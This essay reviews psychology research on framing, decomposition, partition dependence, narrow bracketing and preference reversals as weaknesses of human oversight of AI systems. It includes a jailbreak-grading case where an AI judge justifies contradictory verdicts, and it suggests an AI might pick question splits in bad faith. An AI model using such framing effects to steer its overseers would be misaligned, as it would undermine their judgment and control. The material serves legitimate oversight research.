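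Asking an AI judge the same question again would do little to reduce the effect of wording. When Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts, its answers disagreed on only 0.8% of examples, compared with 5.7% when the wording changed. If this model were run 25 times, it would usually give the same answer each time, so a majority vote would keep any bias from the wording.

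Reading the judge's explanation may not reveal the problem either. In one jailbreak example, the goal was to develop a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. GPT-5 answered yes when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, pointing to specific design elements. It also answered yes when asked whether the same response avoided concrete guidance, explaining that the description was high-level and generic. Either explanation would look reasonable to an overseer who saw only that one.

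## How dividing a question changes the combined answer

After settling the wording and order of every question in the triage tree, a designer still has to decide how many to ask. "Does the program rank seriously ill patients too low?" could stay as one question or become four, about strokes, heart attacks, infections and everything else. The choice can change the combined answer, because people's answers to the parts often don't add up to their answer to the whole, as a perfectly consistent judge's would. In some experiments the gap is as large as the one in the disease problem.

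### Support theory

The best-known theory of this effect comes from Amos Tversky, who also worked on the disease problem, and the psychologist Derek Koehler. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence for it that comes to the judge's mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total:

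P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Now suppose that A₁ and A₂ can't both be true, and that together they cover exactly the same cases as A. The theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ ∨ A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

where ∨ means "or". The left-hand inequality is about unpacking, which replaces a general description with a list of its components. According to the theory, unpacking can add support but never removes it. The right-hand inequality says that support can grow again if the judge considers each component separately and someone adds up the results.

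Suppose a reviewer assigns a support of 2 to "the program will seriously harm a patient this year" and a support of 8 to "it will not." The reviewer then puts the chance of harm at 2/10, or 20%. If listing several ways harm could come about raises the support for harm to 3, the answer becomes 3/11, or 27%. If the question instead lists safeguards, and this raises the support for no harm from 8 to 12, the answer falls to 2/14, or 14%. Both questions are about the same event, and neither contains false information.

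Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%. Other students gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes. Those three categories cover exactly the same deaths as "natural causes", but their estimates add up to 73%, 15 points more than the estimate for natural causes as a whole. Researchers call this subadditivity, because the answer for the whole is less than the sum of the answers for the parts.

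The sum was more accurate than the estimate from students who saw the general description, since well over 90% of American deaths at the time had natural causes. Subadditivity doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, and an overseer who always trusted the answer to the undivided question would have done worse here.

There are a few explanations of why the parts get so much. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* describes two of them: a list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, and it can make possibilities they already had in mind more salient. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* has a different account. It supposes that people estimate a probability by bringing a small number of examples to mind, and that they pull the result towards one half because so few examples are weak evidence. Each separate question then adds about the same amount, c, to the total,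 so the estimates for M parts exceed the estimate for the whole by

(M − 1) × c

If three parts produce an excess of 15 points, c is 7.5 points, and dividing natural causes into five parts would produce an excess of 30. The formula also explains why people's answers usually add up to 100% when a question has only two possible outcomes. The pull towards one half raises the estimate for the less likely outcome by as much as it lowers the estimate for the other.

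Experience with the subject doesn't remove the effect. In a 1995 study by Donald Redelmeier, Koehler, Tversky and a colleague, physicians read about a patient with abdominal pain. Those given two possible diagnoses and "none of the above" assigned "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Others saw a list with three more diagnoses, and they assigned those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, people's estimates for the possible diagnoses of three patients added up to more than 100% on all three response scales, and the excess grew when the list was longer. Similarly, 32 men experienced in planning searches for missing people became more confident that a person was outside the search area after considering the ways the person might have left it. In a real search, that could send people and equipment to the wrong place.

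Tversky and Koehler found that subadditivity was weaker when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. So a leaf question about how many of the next 100 patients the program will misjudge is probably a little less affected than one about the chance that it misjudges a given patient.

### Lists that lower the estimate

The effect of unpacking on an estimate depends on what the list contains, so overseers can't rely on discounting long lists. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) varied whether the listed components were typical of the category. Listing typical components had no effect on the estimate, and listing atypical ones lowered it.

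One of their descriptions was death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease". It covers every disease, just as "disease" does, yet people judged it less likely. An earlier study found the same pattern: students thought death from a natural cause was more probable than death from asthma, the flu or some other natural cause. One explanation is that people read the general term more narrowly after seeing the examples. After seeing cirrhosis, a reader may take "any other disease" to mean similar diseases and give too little thought to heart attacks.

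As Sloman and colleagues point out, support theory in its original form can't account for this, because it requires s(A) ≤ s(A₁ ∨ A₂). The theory also predicts that typical lists raise estimates, but Sloman and colleagues found no such rise. These results cast some doubt on the left-hand inequality. The right-hand one, about parts that people judge separately, has much better support and matters more for decomposition, which relies on judging parts separately.

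Even separate estimates for a complete set of possibilities can sum to less than 100%, though. *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, describes conditions in which this happens. For example, some people judged how likely alcohol is to freeze at a lower temperature than petrol, while others judged the reverse. Hardly anyone knows much in favour of either claim, and both got low probabilities.

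The person who writes a question can therefore word it to raise or lower the answer. "Could the program miss a stroke, a heart attack, sepsis or another emergency?" lists emergencies that worry every reviewer. "Could the program miss a snake bite, an electrical burn, a diving injury or another emergency?" covers the same set of emergencies but would probably get a lower answer. A rule that questions must list components wouldn't settle which components to list.

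### What people fail to notice is missing

A decomposition can also omit a component or include it only under "other". The classic experiment on this is Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to organise the ways a system can fail. This one divided the reasons a car might not start into six main branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

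People who saw the full tree assigned about 8 failures in 100 to "all other problems" and 39 to three of the named branches (the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism). Another group saw a tree without those three branches. The failures from those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47, but it rose only to 14. The rest went to the branches still shown, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43.

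Experienced mechanics noticed more of what was missing, but their estimate for the "other" category rose by only about half as much as it should have. The shorter tree looked nearly complete to them too, even though they could presumably have named the ignition system if asked.

Fischhoff and colleagues also tested the opposite change. When they split one branch into two, people judged that part of the car to be more important. Adding detail without changing the main branches had only small effects. This suggests that the number of branches influences people more than the amount of detail in each.

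Leike and colleagues propose having an AI agent check a split for omissions. These results suggest that a human doing the same job would miss many of them. A missing branch also makes the remaining branches look more important than they are, because its share of the probability goes to them.

### The pull towards equal shares

The usual explanation of the fault-tree result was that people underestimate the probability of possibilities they aren't shown. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that the result also has a simpler cause. People given a list of n possibilities start by assigning each a probability of 1/n, then adjust for what they know, usually too little. Their answers therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided, an effect called partition dependence.

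Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe a test that separates the two explanations. People judged the chance that a school other than Wharton would be the next top-ranked business school. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within a single question didn't raise the estimate, probably because everyone had already thought of them. Asking about each school separately did raise the total. A pull towards equal shares can explain this increase, but a failure of memory can't.

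The pull also affects professionals. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose field includes methods for eliciting probabilities, how many members the society would have in five years. Everyone saw five ranges, but for half of them only the top range was above 1,000, while for the other half four ranges were. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the group with one range above 1,000 and 27% in the group with four.

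In another experiment, MBA students trained in probability judged how likely two stock indices were to end the year in each of four ranges. Either one range covered "4,000 or below" or three ranges divided it. Most students knew nothing about the Jakarta index, and the median probability for "4,000 or below" was 25% with one range and 75% with three, exactly what giving all four ranges equal probability would produce. For the more familiar NASDAQ index, the medians were 25% and 50%.

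A simple formula makes these results easier to compare. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a mixture of the judge's own view and the equal share. If b is what the judge would say without any pull, k is the number of categories that make up the event, and n is the number of categories in total, then

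stated probability = (1 − λ) × b + λ × k/n

where λ runs from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the judge just divides equally). Two versions of a question with different values of k/n are enough for a rough estimate of λ. For NASDAQ, k/n went from 25% to 75%, a rise of 50 points, and the answer rose by 25, so λ is about one half.

| Judges and question | Median with fewer categories for the event | Median with more | Implied λ |
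|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students, Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 75% (3 of 4) | 1.0 |
| MBA students, NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 50% (3 of 4) | 0.5 |
| Decision analysts, over 1,000 members | 12% (1 of 5) | 27% (4 of 5) | 0.25 |

These values are only rough, since the two medians in each row come from different groups of people. But the order makes sense, because the pull is weakest where the judges know most. Other experiments agree. When people watched shapes flash on a screen and then estimated how often each had appeared, more practice reduced the pull towards equal shares without removing it. This is awkward for scalable oversight, which exists for questions that the judge knows little about. (Clemen and Ulu also propose a way to correct for the pull, and report preliminary evidence that it works.)

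A judge who knows nothing about n possibilities can reasonably give each the same probability, but n comes from whoever wrote the question, and sometimes a small change of wording changes it. In a 2003 study by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, students judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, and the median answer was 30%. When the question was whether the week's hottest day would be Sunday, the median was 15%, close to one in seven. The first wording suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't), while the second suggests seven, one for each day.

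Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of that paper's experiments with 603 Americans. They found the effect again, but it was mostly smaller. The two medians for Sunday were 24% and 15%. The median estimate of a job candidate's chance of an offer was 70% when the question suggested two outcomes and 50% when it suggested ten. A question about which company's share price would rise most showed no clear effect.

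They also repeated an experiment in which people chose between a safe payment and a bet, without stating a probability. In the original, 23% took the bet under one wording and 11% under the other. The effect disappeared in the replication, where 21% and 24% did. This doesn't establish that choices are immune to wording, because the bet was also about share prices, where the wording had no clear effect on the estimates either. If choices were immune, a protocol could ask for them instead of numbers. Other evidence on choices is mixed. In *Partition dependence in consumer choice*, three experiments with 300 people found no reliable effect of dividing sweets among bowls, although another team had replicated the original finding.

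### Splitting the criteria

Many verdicts need weights as well as probabilities. A reviewer comparing two triage programs might score each one on safety and cost, decide how much each criterion matters, and take a weighted average. The weights express the reviewer's values, and dividing a criterion changes the weights too.

Martin Weber found this in 1983 with people choosing a car. Some weighted four criteria, including cost per mile. Others saw cost per mile split into depreciation and yearly running costs, and gave the two a higher total weight than the single criterion had received. In 1988, Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt ran a larger test, in which eight groups of business students weighted the income, security and career opportunities of future jobs. Different groups saw different objectives divided in two. One group gave job security a weight of 0.30. Another group,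 which saw it divided into the stability of the firm and the security of one's own position, gave those parts 0.20 and 0.24, a total of 0.44.

The same bias appeared with several methods of asking for weights. The students clearly had priorities, but the number of boxes still had an effect. When there were four or more criteria, about 80% of the students gave the heaviest one more than three times the weight of the lightest. However, Mari Pöyhönen, Hans Vrolijk and Raimo Hämäläinen reported in 2001 that dividing a criterion can lower its total weight as well as raise it.

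Here is how this could change a decision. Program X scores 80 on safety and 40 on cost, and Program Y scores 40 on safety and 80 on cost. With equal weights, both get 60. Now someone divides safety into three criteria, such as missed emergencies, delays and errors in the records, and X scores 80 and Y scores 40 on each of them. A consistent reviewer would give the three new criteria one sixth each, so that safety still counted for half, and the programs would still tie. Full equality across the four criteria would give safety three quarters. If the reviewer's weights drift halfway there, safety gets 62.5% and cost gets 37.5%:

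- X scores 0.625 × 80 + 0.375 × 40 = 65.
- Y scores 0.625 × 40 + 0.375 × 80 = 55.

X now wins by 10 points. If the designer had divided cost into three criteria instead, Y would have won by the same margin. The halfway drift is an assumption, but the NASDAQ answers imply a drift of that size.

The split can overturn a clear preference as well as break a tie. Suppose the reviewer cares more about cost and would give safety a weight of only 37.5%. Y then leads by 65 to 55. After the same split and halfway drift, safety has a weight of 56.25% and X wins by 62.5 to 57.5, even though the scores are all correct and the reviewer answered every question sincerely.

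In some cases, the higher weight on safety may well be the more considered one, because the list showed the reviewer how much "safety" covers. But this can't justify the weights from both splits, since dividing cost instead would have shifted the same reviewer's weights the other way.

### Splitting a labelling task

The designer of a protocol also has to decide how to present its questions on a screen, which is itself a small decomposition. People who label training data for AI systems often answer several questions about each item, and a designer can put these on one screen or divide them over several. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether dividing the questions changes the labels and the models trained on those labels.

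One experiment randomly assigned 917 American annotators to five layouts of a labelling task. In every layout, the annotators used the same definitions and examples to decide whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Three people labelled each of the 3,000 tweets in each layout.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
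| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It let annotators tick one box, both boxes or "neither", so perhaps some ticked one and moved on. A separate screen makes them consider the second question. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

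Splitting the task also had a drawback. In the last two layouts, annotators went through up to 50 tweets for one label and then through the same tweets again for the other. Each label was less common when it came in the second round than in the first. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired annotators may have done worse work in the second round. The effects of division, order and fatigue are hard to separate here, so the differences between rows don't measure the effect of splitting alone.

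The researchers then trained a separate language model, a version of BERT, on the labels from each layout. The model trained on the single-screen labels was the least accurate at recognising offensive language on a test set that combined all five layouts. It scored 77.2%, against 79.2% to 80.2% for the others, on a measure that counts both classes equally. This difference was small, but the models' individual predictions differed more. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, agreement about offensive language was 0.86 to 0.90 among the four split-screen models, but 0.68 to 0.75 between them and the single-screen model.

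Nobody can say which layout gave the right labels. Kern and colleagues note that if each tweet has a true label, the effect of the layout is a kind of noise. If the labels from different layouts are equally valid, the designer's choice of layout changes the concept the model learns.

### When splitting improves accuracy

Dividing a question can still improve the answer despite these biases, and psychologists knew this before most of the biases had names. In 1975, Scott Armstrong, William Denniston and Matt Gordon gave 151 people estimation problems, such as how much of a certain kind of camera film Americans had used in a year. Half answered directly, while the others estimated components, which the researchers combined. The decomposed estimates were more accurate, especially on problems that people knew little about.

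The reason is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10, but the answer is also the product of three quantities, each of which people can guess to within a factor of 2. If the three errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. Even if all three guesses are too high by a factor of 2, the product is only 8 times too high, which is still better than the direct guess.

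The same arithmetic shows that if people can already guess the answer to within a factor of 2, multiplying three guesses of that quality gives a less accurate answer. Donald MacGregor and Armstrong tested this in 1994. They first reanalyzed two earlier studies, in which decomposition had improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers but not on six more ordinary ones. In their new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but on other problems it often made the estimates less accurate.

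This fits the condition that Bowkis and colleagues set for oversight, that people must judge the parts more reliably than the whole. It's partly encouraging, because overseers usually want help with uncertain questions. But the gain depends on errors partly cancelling. Errors from subadditivity and the pull towards equal shares don't cancel, because they push many parts in the same direction. If a reviewer overestimates each of five factors by 10%, their product is 61% too high.

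The questions in these studies also had answers that someone could look up, and the researchers chose the split in good faith. The value questions in an oversight tree don't have such answers, and an AI that picks one decomposition out of many may not choose it in good faith.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

The closest test of decomposition as an oversight method is the 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others at the research organisation Ought. They studied whether people who each see one small piece of an argument can jointly tell whether its conclusion is true. Zhang and colleagues cite the experiment's discouraging result.

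An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false (for example, that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations). The expert then built the best case for the claim, using smaller claims and quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and said how likely it was to hold. At depth 0, the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the argument had an intermediate layer of smaller claims. It had a little over four steps on average, and different judges assessed different steps.

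The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgments in total. Ought counted an argument as sound only if every step passed. This rule protects against false claims, because one bad step is enough to reject an argument, but it can also reject sound arguments for true claims. If judges pass each good step 90% of the time, a sound argument with four steps passes 66% of the time, and one with twenty steps only 12%.

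| Depth | Accuracy | Share of true claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

Accuracy rises with depth, and 0.69 is clearly better than the 0.51 that someone would get by rejecting every claim. But Ought chose two settings after seeing the results, separately for each depth: the passing mark for a step, and which of the judges' answers counted (for example, the lowest or the middle one). With three other combinations of settings, accuracy at depth 2 was 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55. Ought says that the data don't show whether depth 2 is better than depth 1. The results therefore give some reason to think that showing judges evidence helps, but little reason to think that dividing the argument further does.

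The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average answer was usually above 50% even for false claims.

With one fixed pair of settings, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Both looked relevant, but neither established that the reviewer was pleased because of the politics. The reviewer in fact admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing.

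In other cases, a short quotation misled judges because they couldn't see the rest of the review. One argument was that a film was about "high-school activists", supported by a quoted line that called them rich kids angry at their parents. It was fairly clear from the full review that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were scattered through the text and hard to fit into a short rebuttal. A judge who could read the whole review would probably have noticed them.

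The judges also rejected twelve true claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of these rejections. In six cases, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree, as when a reviewer implies over a paragraph that a film is good without saying so.

Ought proposed better instructions, rebuttals in the expert's own words, and larger trees with simpler steps. These changes might well help, and the experiment was an early one with arguments of only a few steps. The simpler steps are more doubtful because they would make each judgment easier but show each judge less of the review, and many of the mistakes came from judges not seeing enough of it.

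## When separate choices and comparisons contradict one another

Ought's judges went wrong partly because each saw so little of the film review. But people who have every relevant fact can still contradict themselves if they answer linked questions one at a time. In one form of this, which economists call narrow bracketing, people make each of several linked choices without considering their combined result.

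### Two sensible choices with a bad total

The best-known example comes from the same 1981 paper as the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions about money and asked them to read both before answering:

- Take a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 75% chance of gaining nothing.
- Take a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000 and a 25% chance of losing nothing.

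In the first decision, 84% took the sure gain, and in the second, 87% took the gamble, as prospect theory predicts. Altogether, 73% made both of these choices, and only 3% took the gamble in the first decision and the sure loss in the second.

The problem appears when we add up the outcomes of each pair. Someone who takes the sure $240 and then loses the gamble ends up with $240 − $1,000 = −$760. Someone who wins the first gamble and takes the sure loss ends up with $1,000 − $750 = $250.

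| Pair of choices | With a 25% chance | With a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and gamble on the loss (popular) | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| Gamble on the gain and sure loss (unpopular) | gain $250 | lose $750 |

The unpopular pair has the same odds and is $10 better in both outcomes, so it dominates the popular one. No attitude to risk could justify preferring the popular pair. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two combined gambles, all of them chose the better one.

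A reviewer of the triage program could make the same mistake. Suppose that in one leaf question the reviewer chooses between an update for the main hospital that will prevent 24 missed emergencies a year for sure and one that has a 25% chance of preventing 100. In another, the reviewer chooses between a cheaper version for a small clinic that will add 75 missed emergencies for sure and one that has a 75% chance of adding 100. A reviewer with the usual preferences takes the sure gain at the hospital and the gamble at the clinic. With good luck or bad, that leads to one more missed emergency than the opposite pair of answers. Neither answer looks wrong by itself, and a procedure that acts on each leaf separately has no step at which anyone would notice the problem.

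This example works because people treat gains and losses differently, so someone without that habit might seem to be safe. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that hardly any pattern of preferences gives protection. Their theorem uses the risk premium, which is how much expected money a person would give up to avoid a gamble. If L is a gamble with the expected value E(L), and the person finds it exactly as good as a sure payment of CE(L), the premium is

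π(L) = E(L) − CE(L)

If adding the same sum to every outcome of L changes the premium by more than some amount δ, then for some pair of unrelated two-option choices, a narrow bracketer will take a combination that another available combination beats by δ.

For example, suppose a woman values a coin flip for $0 or $100 at $40, and a coin flip for $1,000 or $1,100 at $1,048. Her premium is $10 for the small flip and $2 for the large one. This is ordinary, because a $100 swing is less worrying to someone who is sure of $1,000. If we offer her $41 in place of the small flip, she takes it. If we offer her $1,047 in place of the large flip, she keeps the flip. She ends up with $1,041 or $1,141. The opposite choices would have given her $1,047 or $1,147 with the same odds, so she is $6 worse off.

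The only safe people are those whose premium stays the same when a fixed sum is added to every outcome. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion and widely agree that it isn't the best description of real people. Rabin and Weizsäcker also show that someone who brackets only slightly is vulnerable to some pair of choices, but they don't show how often such pairs come up in ordinary life. A person might never meet one by accident, though someone who knew that person's preferences could construct one.

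Their experiments suggest that people usually bracket narrowly. In a London laboratory, 53 people faced Tversky and Kahneman's choices with the amounts divided by 100 and paid in pounds, and 28% chose the dominated pair. When the experimenters listed the four possible totals instead, none of 45 people chose it. A survey of the American public used larger, hypothetical sums and found higher rates of dominated choices.

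| Choices in the survey | Took the dominated pair, choices shown separately | Took it, totals shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's original amounts | 66% | 6% |
| A pair with outcomes between −$1,550 and $1,600 | 40% | 3% |
| $0 or an even chance of −$500 and $600, then −$500 or an even chance of −$1,000 and $0 | 50% | 29% |

Showing the totals nearly removed the mistake in two of the three cases. In the third, 29% of people still took an option that was plainly worse, and Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that they have no good explanation. Putting the two decisions on the same screen did not help. For the pair in the last row, 53% of people made the mistake in that format, and 44% did when four other tasks came between the decisions. So an overseer who wants consistent answers has to add up the combinations for the judge, but a large tree has far too many to list.

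Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people bracketed narrowly in about 89% of decisions. They assume that everyone has the same underlying tastes, so the exact figure is doubtful. They found no significant effect of education.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

People can also rank two options one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing or rating them, which is called a preference reversal. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose between bets of similar average value. One bet in each pair had a high chance of a small prize, and the other had a low chance of a large prize. Later the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the 173 students asked for more money for the riskier one.

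The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted this finding. In 1979 they published experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected that the students might have had no reason to think carefully, been indifferent between the bets, or misunderstood what a selling price was. In one of their pairs, the safer bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and the riskier one had an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. One group answered for a flat fee. The other played some of their bets for real money, under rules that rewarded them for stating their true prices.

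The reversals persisted with real money at stake. When people chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time without real money and 70% of the time with it. Reversals in the other direction were much rarer, at 11% and 13%, so carelessness alone can't explain the pattern.

People's preferences might form a cycle, or their preferences might be consistent and their prices wrong. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to separate these explanations. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the riskier one at $6. The experimenter then asks them to choose between each bet and $5 in cash. If the prices are accurate, this person should choose the riskier bet over $5, and $5 over the safer bet. Together with the original choice, that would be a cycle. But if they prefer $5 to the riskier bet, they have overpriced it.

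Of the reversals that could be classified, only 10% were cycles. In about 66%, people had overpriced the riskier bet, in 6% they had underpriced the safer one, and in 18% they had done both. People probably overpriced the riskier bet because a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts, so the $16 prize counts for more in the price than in the choice. The 10% figure may not hold for other kinds of options, since some later experiments without any pricing still found systematic cycles.

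*Preference Reversals*, by Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), found that people took significantly longer to make choices that later turned out to be part of a reversal than to make other choices. In their account, people have only a rough idea of what each bet is worth, so close choices are slow and easily contradicted, and overpricing pushes most of the contradictions in the same direction.

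Some developers of AI systems ask people to score single outputs, and others ask which of two outputs is better. If one triage program offers a likely small improvement and another offers an unlikely large one, reviewers might place a higher value on the second when they rate each separately, yet install the first when asked to choose between them. The format of the question can therefore determine which program reviewers favour, even when the wording is fair.

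### One at a time or side by side

The number of options shown has a similar effect. Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller one and $27 for the larger one. People who saw only one offered more for the smaller dictionary, an average of $24 compared with $20 for the larger.

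Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number has little effect until there is another to compare it with. A torn cover is easy to recognize as a defect even without a comparison. When people judge options separately, they therefore give too much weight to features that are easy to judge, even ones they would call less important.

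In a 1998 experiment, people who saw only one of two sets of dishes offered less for the larger set than for the smaller one. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus 16 cups and saucers, 9 of which were broken, so it had 7 more good pieces. People who saw only one set offered $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger, while those who saw both offered $30 for the smaller and $32 for the larger.

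Decomposition usually produces separate judgments, because a leaf question tends to be about one thing. A reviewer who sees each report alone may rate a triage program tested on 20,000 patients, whose report lists minor faults, below a program tested on 10,000 patients with a tidy report. The same reviewer would probably reverse that order after seeing both reports together. A debate between two proposals, such as Alaska and Bali, presents them together from the start.

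Comparing options side by side isn't always more accurate than judging them separately. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that comparison can exaggerate small differences that people would never notice while living with one of the options. A judge who compares two programs might pay a lot for a wait that is two minutes shorter, even though no patient could notice the difference.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

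Even if a protocol uses only side-by-side choices, the choices may not fit together. Consider three triage programs:

| Program | Emergencies caught in every 100 | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 minutes |
| B | 92 | 30 minutes |
| C | 94 | 40 minutes |

A reviewer cares most about catching emergencies but knows that the test figures are imprecise. So the reviewer treats a difference of less than 3 emergencies caught as a tie and picks the program with the shorter wait. A beats B and B beats C, because each pair differs by only 2 and the winner has the shorter wait. But C catches 4 more emergencies than A, so C beats A. Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A is an example of intransitive preferences, yet the rule that produced them seems sensible and many careful people would probably accept it.

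Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tested whether people choose this way. He used five gambles, each with a prize and a chance of winning it.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as a slice of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference between neighbouring slices and take the larger prize, but to notice the big difference between a and e and take the better chance.

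Tversky began with 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the 8 whose answers in a trial session fitted this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between the options in each pair 20 times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles of this kind in their majority choices. By Tversky's test, five students' cycles were too strong to be due to chance.

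A second experiment was closer to the work of an overseer. Students compared college applicants, each with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students, estimated how large a gap in ability each tended to ignore, and created new applicants with scores spaced around that gap. About 31% of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20% he would expect from people with consistent but wavering preferences. None of the 15 noticed their cycles, and a few firmly denied having made them and asked to see his records.

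The selection limits what these results can show. Tversky said he was asking whether reliable cycles can occur and under what conditions, and he made no claim about how common they are. He also doubted that the students were irrational. His experiments were designed to exploit their habit of ignoring small differences, but he thought the habit saves effort and usually leads to a good choice, as long as "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods".

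### Do people really have cycles?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) made the most thorough criticism in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They argue that Tversky and many later researchers confused changing preferences with self-contradictory ones.

Their example is a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks whichever meeting place is nearer. She teaches by the alumni centre on Mondays, by the library on Wednesdays and by the coffee shop on Fridays. Over many weeks, she picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. Her choices appear to form a cycle, but on any given day she ranks the places consistently by distance.

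Changing rankings can explain only so much, however. On any occasion when a consistent person ranks C above A, that person must also rank B above A or C above B. So the share of choices for C over A can't exceed the other two shares added together. If P(A, B) is the probability of choosing A over B, this gives the condition

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

The professor's record comes to ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1, just within the limit. For Tversky's student, the choices among gambles a, c and e come to 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which exceeds it. But with only 20 choices for each pair, an excess of this size could easily be due to chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested the choices of all eight of Tversky's students, six exceeded the limit for at least one set of gambles, but only one did so by clearly more than chance could explain.

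They then reran the experiment with 18 unselected students, using updated versions of Tversky's prizes and two new sets of gambles. Each student made 818 choices. Of the 54 sets of results (18 students, three kinds of gamble), 2 broke the condition significantly, both from the same person. Random error alone would produce about that many. They estimate their test would have detected a real violation about three quarters of the time, so they probably didn't miss widespread cycles.

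Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) disagree in the newest reply, *Violations of transitive preference*. They reanalysed Tversky's data and four repetitions of his study, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. They compared how well different explanations predict the data, rather than testing only whether the data rule out changing rankings. One of their models can produce true cycles. In it, people weigh the difference in chance against the difference in prize, and larger differences count for either more or less than their size would suggest.

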